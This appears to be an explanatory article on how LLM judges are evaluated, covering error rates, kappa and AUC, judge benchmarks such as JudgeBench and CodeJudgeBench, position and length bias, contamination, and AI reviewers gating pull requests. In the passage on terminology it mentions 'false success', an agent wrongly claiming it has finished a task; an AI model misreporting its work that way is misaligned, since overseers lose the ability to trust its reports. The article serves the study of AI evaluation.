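# Evaluating LLM Judges: Fixed Benchmarks, Checks in Real Workflows, and Errors in Code Review

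## What an LLM judge is and how its errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to grade the output of an AI system. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a summary or code, and sometimes the judge is the same model that produced it. AI developers use judges to compare versions of their models, researchers use them to score experiments too large for human graders, and software teams use them to check code before it goes into a product. People usually measure how often a judge makes mistakes by running it on a fixed set of items with known right answers. A judge that scores well on this test may or may not do as well on real code, where its verdicts have consequences.

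The practice became popular in 2023 with Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Others had tried the idea before, but not systematically. Open-ended chatbot answers have no single correct text to compare them with, and human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judge answers to a question set called MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, described using LLMs as judges as the dominant way of evaluating language models and pointed to hundreds of documented commercial deployments.

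Code can need an LLM judge even though it can be run, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Jin and Chen (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that many reviewers have little more to go on than the code and a description of what it should do.

### Comparing, scoring, and passing or failing

In the comparison format, the judge receives a task and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits ranking models, but it has two drawbacks for code. The judge can pick a winner from two broken patches, so a win does not mean that the code works. Many judges also show position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues countered this by asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and counting a win only when the same answer won both times.

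In the scoring format, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 5, often with a rubric that describes each level. Someone then has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a decision. A finer scale helps less than one might expect. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 chatbot answers in five formats and found that a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels.

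The pass-or-fail format reduces the output to one bit. Jin and Chen's simplest prompt gives the model a requirement and a program, asks whether the code meets the requirement, and allows only "Yes" or "No". Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, used a variant in which the model rates a function 0 or 1 and gives a reason. The format fits code review, where a change is either merged or not, but it cannot rank answers. When Gondara and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts to pick the best of several answers, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77 to 78% of prompts, so most of the selections were random.

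A judge in any of these formats may also receive a reference solution. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. Crupi and colleagues withheld references because a reviewer of new code does not normally have a correct version.

The format is only one of the choices that make up a judge. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, treats the judge to be validated as the full combination of model and version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words) and threshold. On that view, "GPT-4 is 80% accurate as a judge" is incomplete because it names only the model, and a team that rewrites its prompt needs to test the judge again.

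### One pull request, from submission to merge

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it becomes part of the product. Suppose an online shop's discount codes expire a day early for customers in some time zones. A developer, or an AI coding agent working for one, writes a twenty-line fix in a separate copy of the code. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those lines into the main version. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the changed lines. The colleague might ask what happens on the last day of February, and the developer adds a line to handle that case. Once the colleague approves, somebody merges the change and customers get the new code.

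On GitHub, the largest host for such work, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. A request for changes blocks the merge only if the project has set a rule to that effect, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

An LLM judge can enter at the reviewer's step. Many teams want one there, because coding agents now produce changes faster than people can read them. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said that their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

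The effect of the judge's verdict depends on the settings. According to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot reviewer only leaves comments by default, and the shop's developer may ignore them. Since September 2026, an administrator can also let Copilot approve changes, and its approval then counts toward the number the project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The administrator can limit this to certain files, and the approval lapses if the developer pushes new code afterward.

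Both arrangements are operational screens, meaning checks that run during real work and whose verdict should affect what happens next. A screen that can block a change is a gate. A mistaken objection from a judge that only comments takes the developer some time to read, but the same objection from a gate delays a working fix. A judge that can approve changes may let through a bug that a second human reader would have caught.

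A static judge benchmark takes the same pull request out of the workflow. Its makers store the bug description and the proposed fix with a reference label (the verdict that counts as correct), then ask the judge for its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) did this with 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. The reviewer received the issue text and the patched code in a container without internet access. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, and it had to return pass or fail. The labels came mainly from a strengthened set of tests that the reviewer could not see.

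That set-up is close to real reviewing, except that no developer was waiting for the verdict. In a real workflow, the developer may argue with a rejection, rewrite good code to satisfy the judge, or learn to skip its comments. Labels are often missing too, because usually nobody goes back to establish that a rejected fix was right, and an accepted bug may surface months later or never. OpenAI has a model review every internal pull request, and Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that deployment revealed complexities that static benchmarks had missed.

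### Two kinds of error and the measures built on them

A false acceptance occurs when the judge passes code that is wrong, a false rejection when it fails code that is correct. Each rate has its own denominator:

- False acceptance rate = buggy changes accepted ÷ all buggy changes
- False rejection rate = correct changes rejected ÷ all correct changes

Suppose a judge misses 45% of buggy changes and rejects 5% of correct ones. These rates are close to those in the study by Shen and colleagues, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones (6%). Suppose also that the judge reviews 1,000 changes, of which 100 are buggy. The share of incoming items that are defective is called the prevalence, and in this example it is 10%.

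| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Correct | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

**Recall** is the share of real defects that the judge flags, here 55 of 100, or 55%. It always equals one minus the false acceptance rate. **Precision** is the share of the judge's flags that are right, here 55 of 100 rejections, which is also 55% but only by coincidence. Precision is this low, even though the judge wrongly rejects just one correct change in twenty, because correct changes outnumber buggy ones nine to one. For judges that leave comments, researchers often measure precision as the share of comments that are right or useful.

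**Accuracy**, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (55 + 855) ÷ 1,000, or 91%. A rule that accepted every change would score 90%.

**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge rejects 10% of changes, and 10% of changes are buggy. If its verdicts were unrelated to whether a change is buggy, they would still be correct in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of cases. The judge is correct in 91% of cases, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

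**Separation (J)**, also called Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge rejects bad items minus the rate at which it rejects good ones: 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. A judge that rejected at random would score 0, whatever share it rejected. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, which is J on another scale, (1 + J) ÷ 2, or 75% here. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) relates J to the gap a judge measures between models. If one coding model's true defect rate is ten percentage points above another's, a judge with a J of 0.5 will on average show a gap of five points.

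**AUC** serves judges that return scores. Every threshold on a scale produces its own pair of error rates, and AUC summarizes the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(correct scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Random guessing scores 0.5. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a judge that gives only pass or fail verdicts, this score equals ½ (1 + recall − false rejection rate). In the example, the judge accepts the correct change and rejects the buggy one in 0.95 × 0.55 = 52.25% of pairs. It gives both changes the same verdict in another 45.5%, and half of these ties count as correct, which brings the total to 0.75.

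Chen and colleagues also identify a problem with AUC. If most correct answers come from easy tasks and most wrong ones from hard tasks, a judge could score above 0.5 by guessing how hard each task is, without reading the answer. They correct for this by comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same task.

### What changes when the mix of items changes

Benchmark makers often include about as many wrong items as correct ones, so that they have enough cases to estimate both error rates. The next table shows the same judge, with the same two error rates, on three streams of code.

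| | 1% buggy | 10% buggy | 50% buggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Separation J | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision of rejections | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% | 75% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct share of accepted changes | 99.5% | 95% | 68% |

The judge scores 75% on the balanced benchmark and 91% in the team's workflow, but it beats accepting everything by 25 points on the benchmark and by only one in the workflow. On the benchmark, 92% of its rejections are right. That figure is a poor forecast for the workflow, where 55% are right. If only one change in a hundred had a bug, nine rejections in ten would be mistaken. Shen and colleagues made a similar calculation for Opus 5.5 at high effort. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, 91.2% of the patches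 it accepts are correct, compared with 83.3% with no reviewer. If half are wrong, 67.5% of those it accepts are correct.

Researchers disagree about whether kappa should be the headline figure. Norman and colleagues favor it because raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. Collot and colleagues object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, and that a correction for chance is irrelevant when one of them is the ground truth. They add that kappa can drop sharply when one class is rare, as in the first column above. They seem right where the labels are reliable, such as when a failing test exposes a real bug. Where the label is one person's opinion of an answer, kappa is a reasonable choice, provided the prevalence is reported with it.

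J also has a limit, because it weighs the two error rates equally. Collot and colleagues describe two judges screening 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which broke safety rules. Judge A caught 63 and wrongly flagged 133 good responses; Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. J favors A, which is the right choice for their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. Someone running a gate might well prefer B, because A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms. For a gate, it is safer to report both error rates together with the expected prevalence.

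A measure that ignores prevalence doesn't automatically carry over to new code either. The table holds the 45% and the 5% constant, but in practice they vary with the kind of bug. All 55 wrong patches in the study by Shen and colleagues had already passed the original benchmark's tests, so the reviewer saw only mistakes subtle enough to get through them. It would probably have higher recall on code with cruder bugs. Finding out how the error rates change requires new measurements, whereas adjusting for a different prevalence takes only arithmetic.

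### One error, several names

Terms such as "false positive" describe different errors in different papers, so readers have to check how each paper uses them. Crupi and colleagues, like Jin and Chen, treat correct code as the positive class, so their false positive is buggy code that the judge accepts. *SemGuard* (2025), which describes a checker that interrupts a model while it is writing code, uses "false positive" for acceptable code that the checker rejects. Shen and colleagues do not use the term.

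| | Judge accepts wrong code | Judge rejects correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Crupi and colleagues; Jin and Chen | false positive | false negative |
| *SemGuard* | | false positive |
| Shen and colleagues | false success | false alarm |

"False success" has a second sense in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), where it means an agent's incorrect claim that it has finished a task. The agent makes this error, not the judge.

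Precision and recall also depend on which class is treated as positive. For the same 1,000 verdicts, the judge in the example has a precision and recall of 55% when "buggy" is the positive class and 95% when "correct" is.

The choice of denominator causes similar confusion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the probability that an output is wrong and accepted from the probability that the judge accepts an output given that it is wrong. For the example judge, these are 4.5% and 45%. A third figure, the share of accepted changes that are buggy, is 45 ÷ 900, or 5%. A vendor could quote any of the three as the rate at which bugs get through. Here "false acceptance rate" always means the second figure, which is 45% in this example.

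### Four views of what counts as evidence

These measures describe a judge's errors on a given set of items, but people disagree about which items and which kinds of test should justify relying on it. Some trust a judge that scores well on fixed benchmarks whose answers can be checked objectively. Others also require stable verdicts that do not depend on irrelevant features such as the order of the answers. A third group wants measurements from the workflow where the judge runs, using the items it receives there and involving the people who act on its verdicts. A fourth group relies mainly on evidence from outside the judge, especially the results of running the code.

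## The case for fixed benchmarks with checkable answers

If two teams each report that their judge is 90% accurate, but each tested it on its own code, the two figures are hard to compare because one team's bugs may have been easier to spot. A static judge benchmark solves this by giving every judge the same items. Anyone can also look up a disputed label or rerun the test when a new model comes out. All of this is much harder in live code review, where labels are often missing.

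Fixed items also make it easier to work out why a judge fails. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares numerical representations of texts instead of writing out a verdict. On a test of spotting made-up facts, the judge scored 58.1%, the same as a rule that always gives the first answer. The item-by-item results showed that the judge was also giving the first answer every time, since it was right on every item where that answer was correct and wrong on all the others.

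The case for fixed benchmarks depends on the quality of their labels, and benchmark makers have changed where they get those labels. *AJ-Bench* (2026) describes a shift from early benchmarks that rewarded agreement with human preferences to later ones that test whether a judge can recognize correct facts and reasoning.

### From human votes to answer keys

MT-Bench, from 2023, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. For labels, human experts cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched these votes more than 80% of the time.

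Human preference votes are reasonable labels for blog posts but poor ones for programs. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that people who grade difficult answers under time pressure may pick the one that is longer or merely sounds plausible. Votes also limit how high a score can go when annotators disagree with each other. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *RewardBench* that accuracy on several older sets of human preferences tops out at 60 to 70% for this reason.

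Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to try to get past that limit. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one, and where possible the rejected answer has a definite fault such as a bug or a wrong fact. The benchmark was designed for reward models, which give answers numerical scores. Developers use these scores to train chatbots toward what people prefer, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gets 50%. Of the 2,985 pairs, 984 compare correct code with a buggy version, in six programming languages. The best of more than 80 models scored 89% overall and 97% on the section with the code and math pairs.

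*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than its predecessor, RewardBench. Most items pair one right answer with three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best reached 84%. The labels vary in quality, though. A program checks whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", and the researchers inspected every math item by hand. For factual accuracy, they accepted a label when two LLMs agreed on it, so those labels depend on LLM judges. RewardBench 2 also has no code category.

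*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues tested their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, in two ways. They first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other test sets. This task is close to what the benchmark tests, and the models' scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how good their picks were. They then trained chatbots with 17 reward models, and here the scores were a weak predictor of the results. They could be used to identify the poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the chatbot in training.

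### How JudgeBench builds and scores a pair

JudgeBench gets its labels from questions whose answers a program can check. Tan and colleagues built each pair as follows:

1. They took a hard question from an existing dataset with known answers. The coding questions come from programming contests.
2. They had one model, GPT-4o, answer the question several times.
3. They checked each answer automatically. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked it again, and they discarded any answer on which the two checks disagreed. These disagreements turned out to be mostly about formatting.
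4. They dropped the question if GPT-4o had got it right every time or wrong every time.
5. They paired a right answer with a wrong one.

The fourth step makes the items difficult. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Using a single model for both answers keeps their style similar, so a judge cannot identify the correct answer by recognizing a model's style.

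To counter position bias, the judge then evaluates each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. It gets no credit if it picks a different answer each time or declares two ties. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore score zero, and one that picked one of the two answers at random each time would score 25%. The 50% baseline that Tan and colleagues use for guessing applies only to a judge that guesses the same answer in both orders.

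The finished JudgeBench set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Later papers sometimes list other categories. Norman and colleagues, for example, mention creative writing, which JudgeBench does not contain. With only 42 coding pairs, each one accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the coding score. OpenAI's o3-mini got all 42 right at its highest effort setting, but a judge with a true error rate of 7% would also get them all right about one time in twenty.

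### Code, tool calls and planted mistakes

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, applied a similar method to code on a larger scale. Their 5,352 pairs cover three tasks. The judge must pick the correct program for a contest problem in 2,103 pairs, the correct repair of a broken program in 2,409, and the correct test case in 840. For programs and repairs, the labels come from running tests, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The judge cannot run anything. It also sees each pair in both orders, but the benchmark averages the two results and does not allow ties, so guessing scores 50%.

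Their main finding is that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, judge code much better than other models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 82% across the three tasks, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model without this kind of reasoning, scored 59%. Special training as a judge did not make up for the difference. Meta's specially trained judge, Self-Taught, scored 56%, while Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model about a ninth of its size, scored 66%.

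These models differ in more than whether they reason, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning caused the difference in their scores. The JudgeBench results for o3-mini are better evidence because they compare the same model at three effort settings. It scored 71% at low effort, 77% at medium and 81% at high, so more reasoning seems to help with hard questions that have a definite answer.

The score also depends on which model wrote the code. When Jiang and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full code without the surrounding explanation, it judged 90% of the pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly but only 73% of its own. In a harder test with five candidate programs per problem, the judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini succeeded on 82% of these items when Claude had written the programs and on 42% when Gemini had. A team whose coding agent is stronger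 than the models that wrote a benchmark's code should probably expect its judge to score lower than the published result.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on tool calls, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software. To renew a contract, for example, an agent might have to find the customer, fetch the old contract and send a new one, with the right inputs at every step. The researchers generated 3,808 such tasks, each with a correct sequence of calls, and wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each request. The hard version is the vaguest, but all three have the same correct sequence. A program scored the agents' calls from 0 to 1 on four aspects, such as the choice of tools and their order. Six LLM judges then scored the same calls 0, 0.5 or 1 on each aspect.

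The headline measure is alignment, which gives partial credit:

alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

If the program gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, their alignment is 75%, so an alignment of 80% does not mean that 80% of verdicts were right. Verma and colleagues put the alignment of a judge whose scores are unrelated to the program's at 50%.

On hard requests, with no correct sequence to consult, all six judges, from a small open model to GPT-5.4, scored roughly 77 to 82%. Individual results ranged from 69 to 85% depending on which model wrote the calls, but for any one writer the judges stayed within about four points of each other, and pooling all six did no better than using the best one. Neither a stronger judge nor reasoning helped much here. When Verma and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in one judge, QwQ-32B, no result changed by more than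 0.3 points.

Some of this ceiling comes from the set-up. The prompt told judges to start from full marks. When the researchers changed this to half marks, alignment rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest writers, but by no more than one point for the other three. The answer key also has only one solution for each request, though a vague request may have several sensible ones. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a human annotator who checked 120 of the hard items agreed with the scoring program 92.7% of the time.

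Seeing the correct sequence helped some judges, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became slightly less accurate. They tended to mark down calls made in a different order, even when that order would have worked equally well.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plants mistakes to make sure its labels are correct. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about a document. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant makes a single mistake in one turn, such as forgetting an earlier instruction or inventing an answer that is not in the document. The judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn with the mistake, and which of seven types of mistake it is.

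Tang and colleagues rate judges and items together on a scale like the one used in chess. A judge has even odds on an item with the same rating as its own, and ten-to-one odds on an item rated 400 points lower. Among 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came last with 762. These ratings rank judges but don't measure how often a judge is wrong. The strict format does make errors easy to diagnose. The weakest judges kept naming evasion as the error type, whatever the real mistake was. One chose it about 42 percentage points more often than it occurred.

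Planting a mistake does not guarantee a reliable label. Automatic checks removed 379 of the 1,200 pairs, and when the researchers read 120 of the remaining pairs, they found 17 ambiguous or wrong. Most of these 17 were among the hardest pairs, so the researchers also dropped the hardest 5% from the published set.

The model that wrote the items is at a disadvantage on JudgeBench but has an advantage on RankJudge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on JudgeBench's pairs of GPT-4o answers and 45% on pairs of its own answers. On RankJudge, GPT-5.5 ranked second on items it had written and seventh on items written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus ranked third on its own items and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The benchmarks probably differ because JudgeBench uses mistakes the model made without noticing, while in RankJudge the model made them on purpose. RankJudge's other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same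 order when the writer changed, so leaving the writer out of the ranking solves most of the problem.

### Saturation

The early JudgeBench scores are now out of date. The table shows them alongside spring 2026 results from a comparison of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues.

| Judge | Original scoring (both orders) | Spring 2026 scoring (one verdict, ties excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 67.6% |
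| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 96.4% |

The two columns cannot be compared directly because the second uses more lenient scoring, which alone raises GPT-4o's score by ten points. Comparing its original 56.6% with Gemini's 96.4% therefore overstates the progress. Within the second column, the share of wrong verdicts still fell from 33% for GPT-4o to about 4% for Gemini. Gemini did this with its built-in reasoning suppressed, which suggests that such reasoning is not the only thing that has made newer models better judges.

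In *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026), three newer judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the same 1,540 puzzle answers against reference answers. Any two judges agreed on 95 to 97% of them, and the paper concludes that judge quality has leveled off. Agreement is weaker evidence of quality than accuracy, since all three could make the same mistake. The study does give one reason to prefer complete answer keys. Opus 4.8 had favored models from its own family by 1.4 points with fragmentary references, and this advantage shrank to 0.3 with complete ones.

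High scores make it harder to compare the top judges on JudgeBench. A judge that scores 96% disagrees with the answer key on only about 13 of the 350 pairs, and the gap between Gemini and Opus is roughly three pairs. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the answer key, a problem code benchmarks also have.

Benchmark makers have responded by building harder items. Tan and colleagues designed their procedure to work on any dataset with checkable answers, so it can produce a new version of JudgeBench from harder questions. Jiang and colleagues had stronger models write the candidate programs, which made the mistakes subtler. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on JudgeBench's coding problems but picked the right program in only 82% of Jiang and colleagues' problems. This approach works, but scores on the new items cannot be compared with scores on the old ones, so it loses part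 of what made fixed benchmarks attractive.

Harder questions do not make the items longer, either. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that JudgeBench answers average 446 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They assembled a benchmark of research reports, surveys and other long texts that average about 9,250 tokens, with labels based on expert judgments. Qwen3-32B, an open model, averaged only 54% accuracy on it with a plain prompt. The two benchmarks also differ in subject, so length may not be the main cause of the low accuracy, but a near-perfect JudgeBench score does not guarantee that a model can judge a long document or a large code change accurately.

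### Exposure to the answers

A judge may also score well because its training data contained the test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 91.8% of some popular multilingual benchmarks had leaked into the training data of major models. People copy new benchmarks into code repositories and forums, and developers then collect those pages for training. Restricting access to a benchmark gives only partial protection, because its contents can still reach a model indirectly, for example through another model's output. Tan and colleagues suspect that contamination explains why reward models reached 97% on RewardBench's math and code pairs, since developers commonly train on the dataset behind the math pairs.

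Benchmark makers have tried to use questions that models haven't seen in training. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that people typed into chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked the set for overlap with twenty widely used tests. JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench take their coding problems from a collection that keeps adding new contest questions. RankJudge can generate a new set whenever the old one leaks.

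Of these, regeneration seems the most durable, because new contest questions soon become old. The latest ones in CodeJudgeBench date from April 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen them along with published solutions. Even if the model had never seen the benchmark's own pairs, knowing the answer to a question is often enough to pick the correct response. Some of the rise in JudgeBench scores may therefore reflect prior exposure. It is impossible to tell how much from the scores alone, but testing models on fresh pairs from new questions could help measure it.

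### One right answer for every wrong one

Pair benchmarks are also artificially balanced. Each item has exactly one right and one wrong answer, and the judge can rely on that. A pull request reviewer usually gets a single change, which may be fine or broken, and in most projects most changes are fine. JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench also leave out every question that the model writing the answers always got right or always got wrong, so both contain little routine code.

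Jiang and colleagues defend pairs by arguing that they reveal differences that single scores hide. When judges rated each program separately from 1 to 5, the right and wrong programs received the same score about half the time. QwQ-32B, for instance, rated the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%, for an AUC of 0.69. When it saw both programs together, it chose correctly 77% of the time. Malik and colleagues also partly address the balance problem. Their items mostly have three wrong answers for each right one, and one category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow.

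This is a good defense of pairs for ranking judges or choosing among several candidate patches, but it does not help much with a gate, which must approve or reject each change. A team running a gate needs the false acceptance and false rejection rates, and a pair score contains neither. A judge could prefer the correct program in every pair and still approve both programs when it sees them one at a time, because the test does not require it to set a threshold for approval. Fixed benchmarks can measure these rates if they use single changes, each with its own label, like the 90 Django patches that Shen and colleagues gave their reviewer.

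## The case for testing consistency and bias as well as accuracy

Two judges can both score 80% on a benchmark while making different kinds of errors. One might get the hardest fifth of the items wrong. The other might pick the first answer whenever its confidence is low, and be right about half of those times because the benchmark shuffles the order. The second judge's verdicts depend partly on the order of the answers, which readers can't tell from the score.

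People concerned about consistency and bias treat an LLM judge as a measuring instrument. A laboratory checks that a new scale shows the same weight twice, and that the reading does not depend on where the object sits on the pan. Similarly, evaluators can repeat a question to the judge, swap the order of the answers, change the formatting or add irrelevant information, and see whether the verdict changes.

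Norman and colleagues ran such checks in March and April 2026 on 21 judges from nine providers, using MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They collected about 541,000 judgments under three protocols:

- **Agreement:** the judge gives one verdict per item, and the researchers compare it with the label.
- **Consistency:** the judge evaluates each item three to five times, in both orders. Seventeen judges took this test, on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.
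- **Bias audit:** the judge sees each MT-Bench pair in both orders, and the researchers record whether it favors a position or the longer answer.

They suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

### Raw agreement and kappa

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human raters 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures averaged 39 points, compared with 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and give it as their main reason for preferring kappa.

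Correcting for chance explains only part of the MT-Bench gap. They give the example of a judge with 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives:

chance agreement = (0.85 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48) = 0.71

With two possible verdicts, raters would agree 71% of the time by chance only if each chose the same position about 82% of the time. But the paper describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, and gives chance agreement as one third, which would make kappa about 0.78.

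The likely explanation is that the two measures cover different items. Raw agreement leaves out the items that human raters called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues reported GPT-4's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench with and without ties, which allows a rough check. The kappas below are calculated from their figures.

| | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
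|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Ties included | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |

The kappa with ties included nearly matches the one in the example. On these numbers, 19 points of the gap come from dropping ties from only one measure, and 17 come from the correction for chance. This split is approximate because it is based on one judge from 2023. RewardBench, which has no ties, is consistent with this explanation. With two balanced labels, kappa should equal twice the raw agreement, minus one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 95.6% therefore implies a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

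A kappa of 0.48 is also better than it sounds, because human raters on MT-Bench scored about the same. With ties included, they agreed with each other 63 to 67% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.45 to 0.51.

Kappa can also become uninformative. RewardBench's standard loading program always puts the right answer first, so a judge's raw agreement is how often it picks the first answer. Its chance agreement is the same number, so every judge gets a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the answers to get usable values. Their advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still sound, as long as both measures cover the same items.

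### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax, rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven judges moved at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Some of this movement is probably noise, because the judges are so close together on MT-Bench that a kappa difference of 0.03 separates 5th place from 15th. On JudgeBench, kappa ranges from 0.27 to 0.88. But Llama's fall, from 84% agreement with the labels on MT-Bench to 66% on JudgeBench, is too large to dismiss. JudgeBench tests for correctness rather than preference, so a team choosing a judge for code should probably give its results more weight.

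### Repeatable verdicts that favor a position

The consistency protocol measures test-retest reliability, which is 1 if a judge always repeats its verdicts and about 0 if it repeats them no more often than chance. To measure position bias, the researchers showed the judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the first answer won. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time, so the bias is the distance between the judge's actual rate and 50%.

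Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the highest reliability of all the judges (0.992) and also the strongest position bias (0.19), meaning that it favored one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, but a biased judge can still be consistent. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on every rerun, so a team that only reran its judge would miss the bias.

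The bias figure can miss problems too, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini picked each position almost equally often (a bias of 0.013), but its flip rate, the share of pairs on which its verdict changed when the order changed, was 14% on MT-Bench and 20% on JudgeBench. The average flip rate was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had rates of 2%.

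The best judges have improved since 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%. However, their test was harder because the same model had written both answers in each pair, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable.

### Answer length

Early LLM judges often favored padded answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

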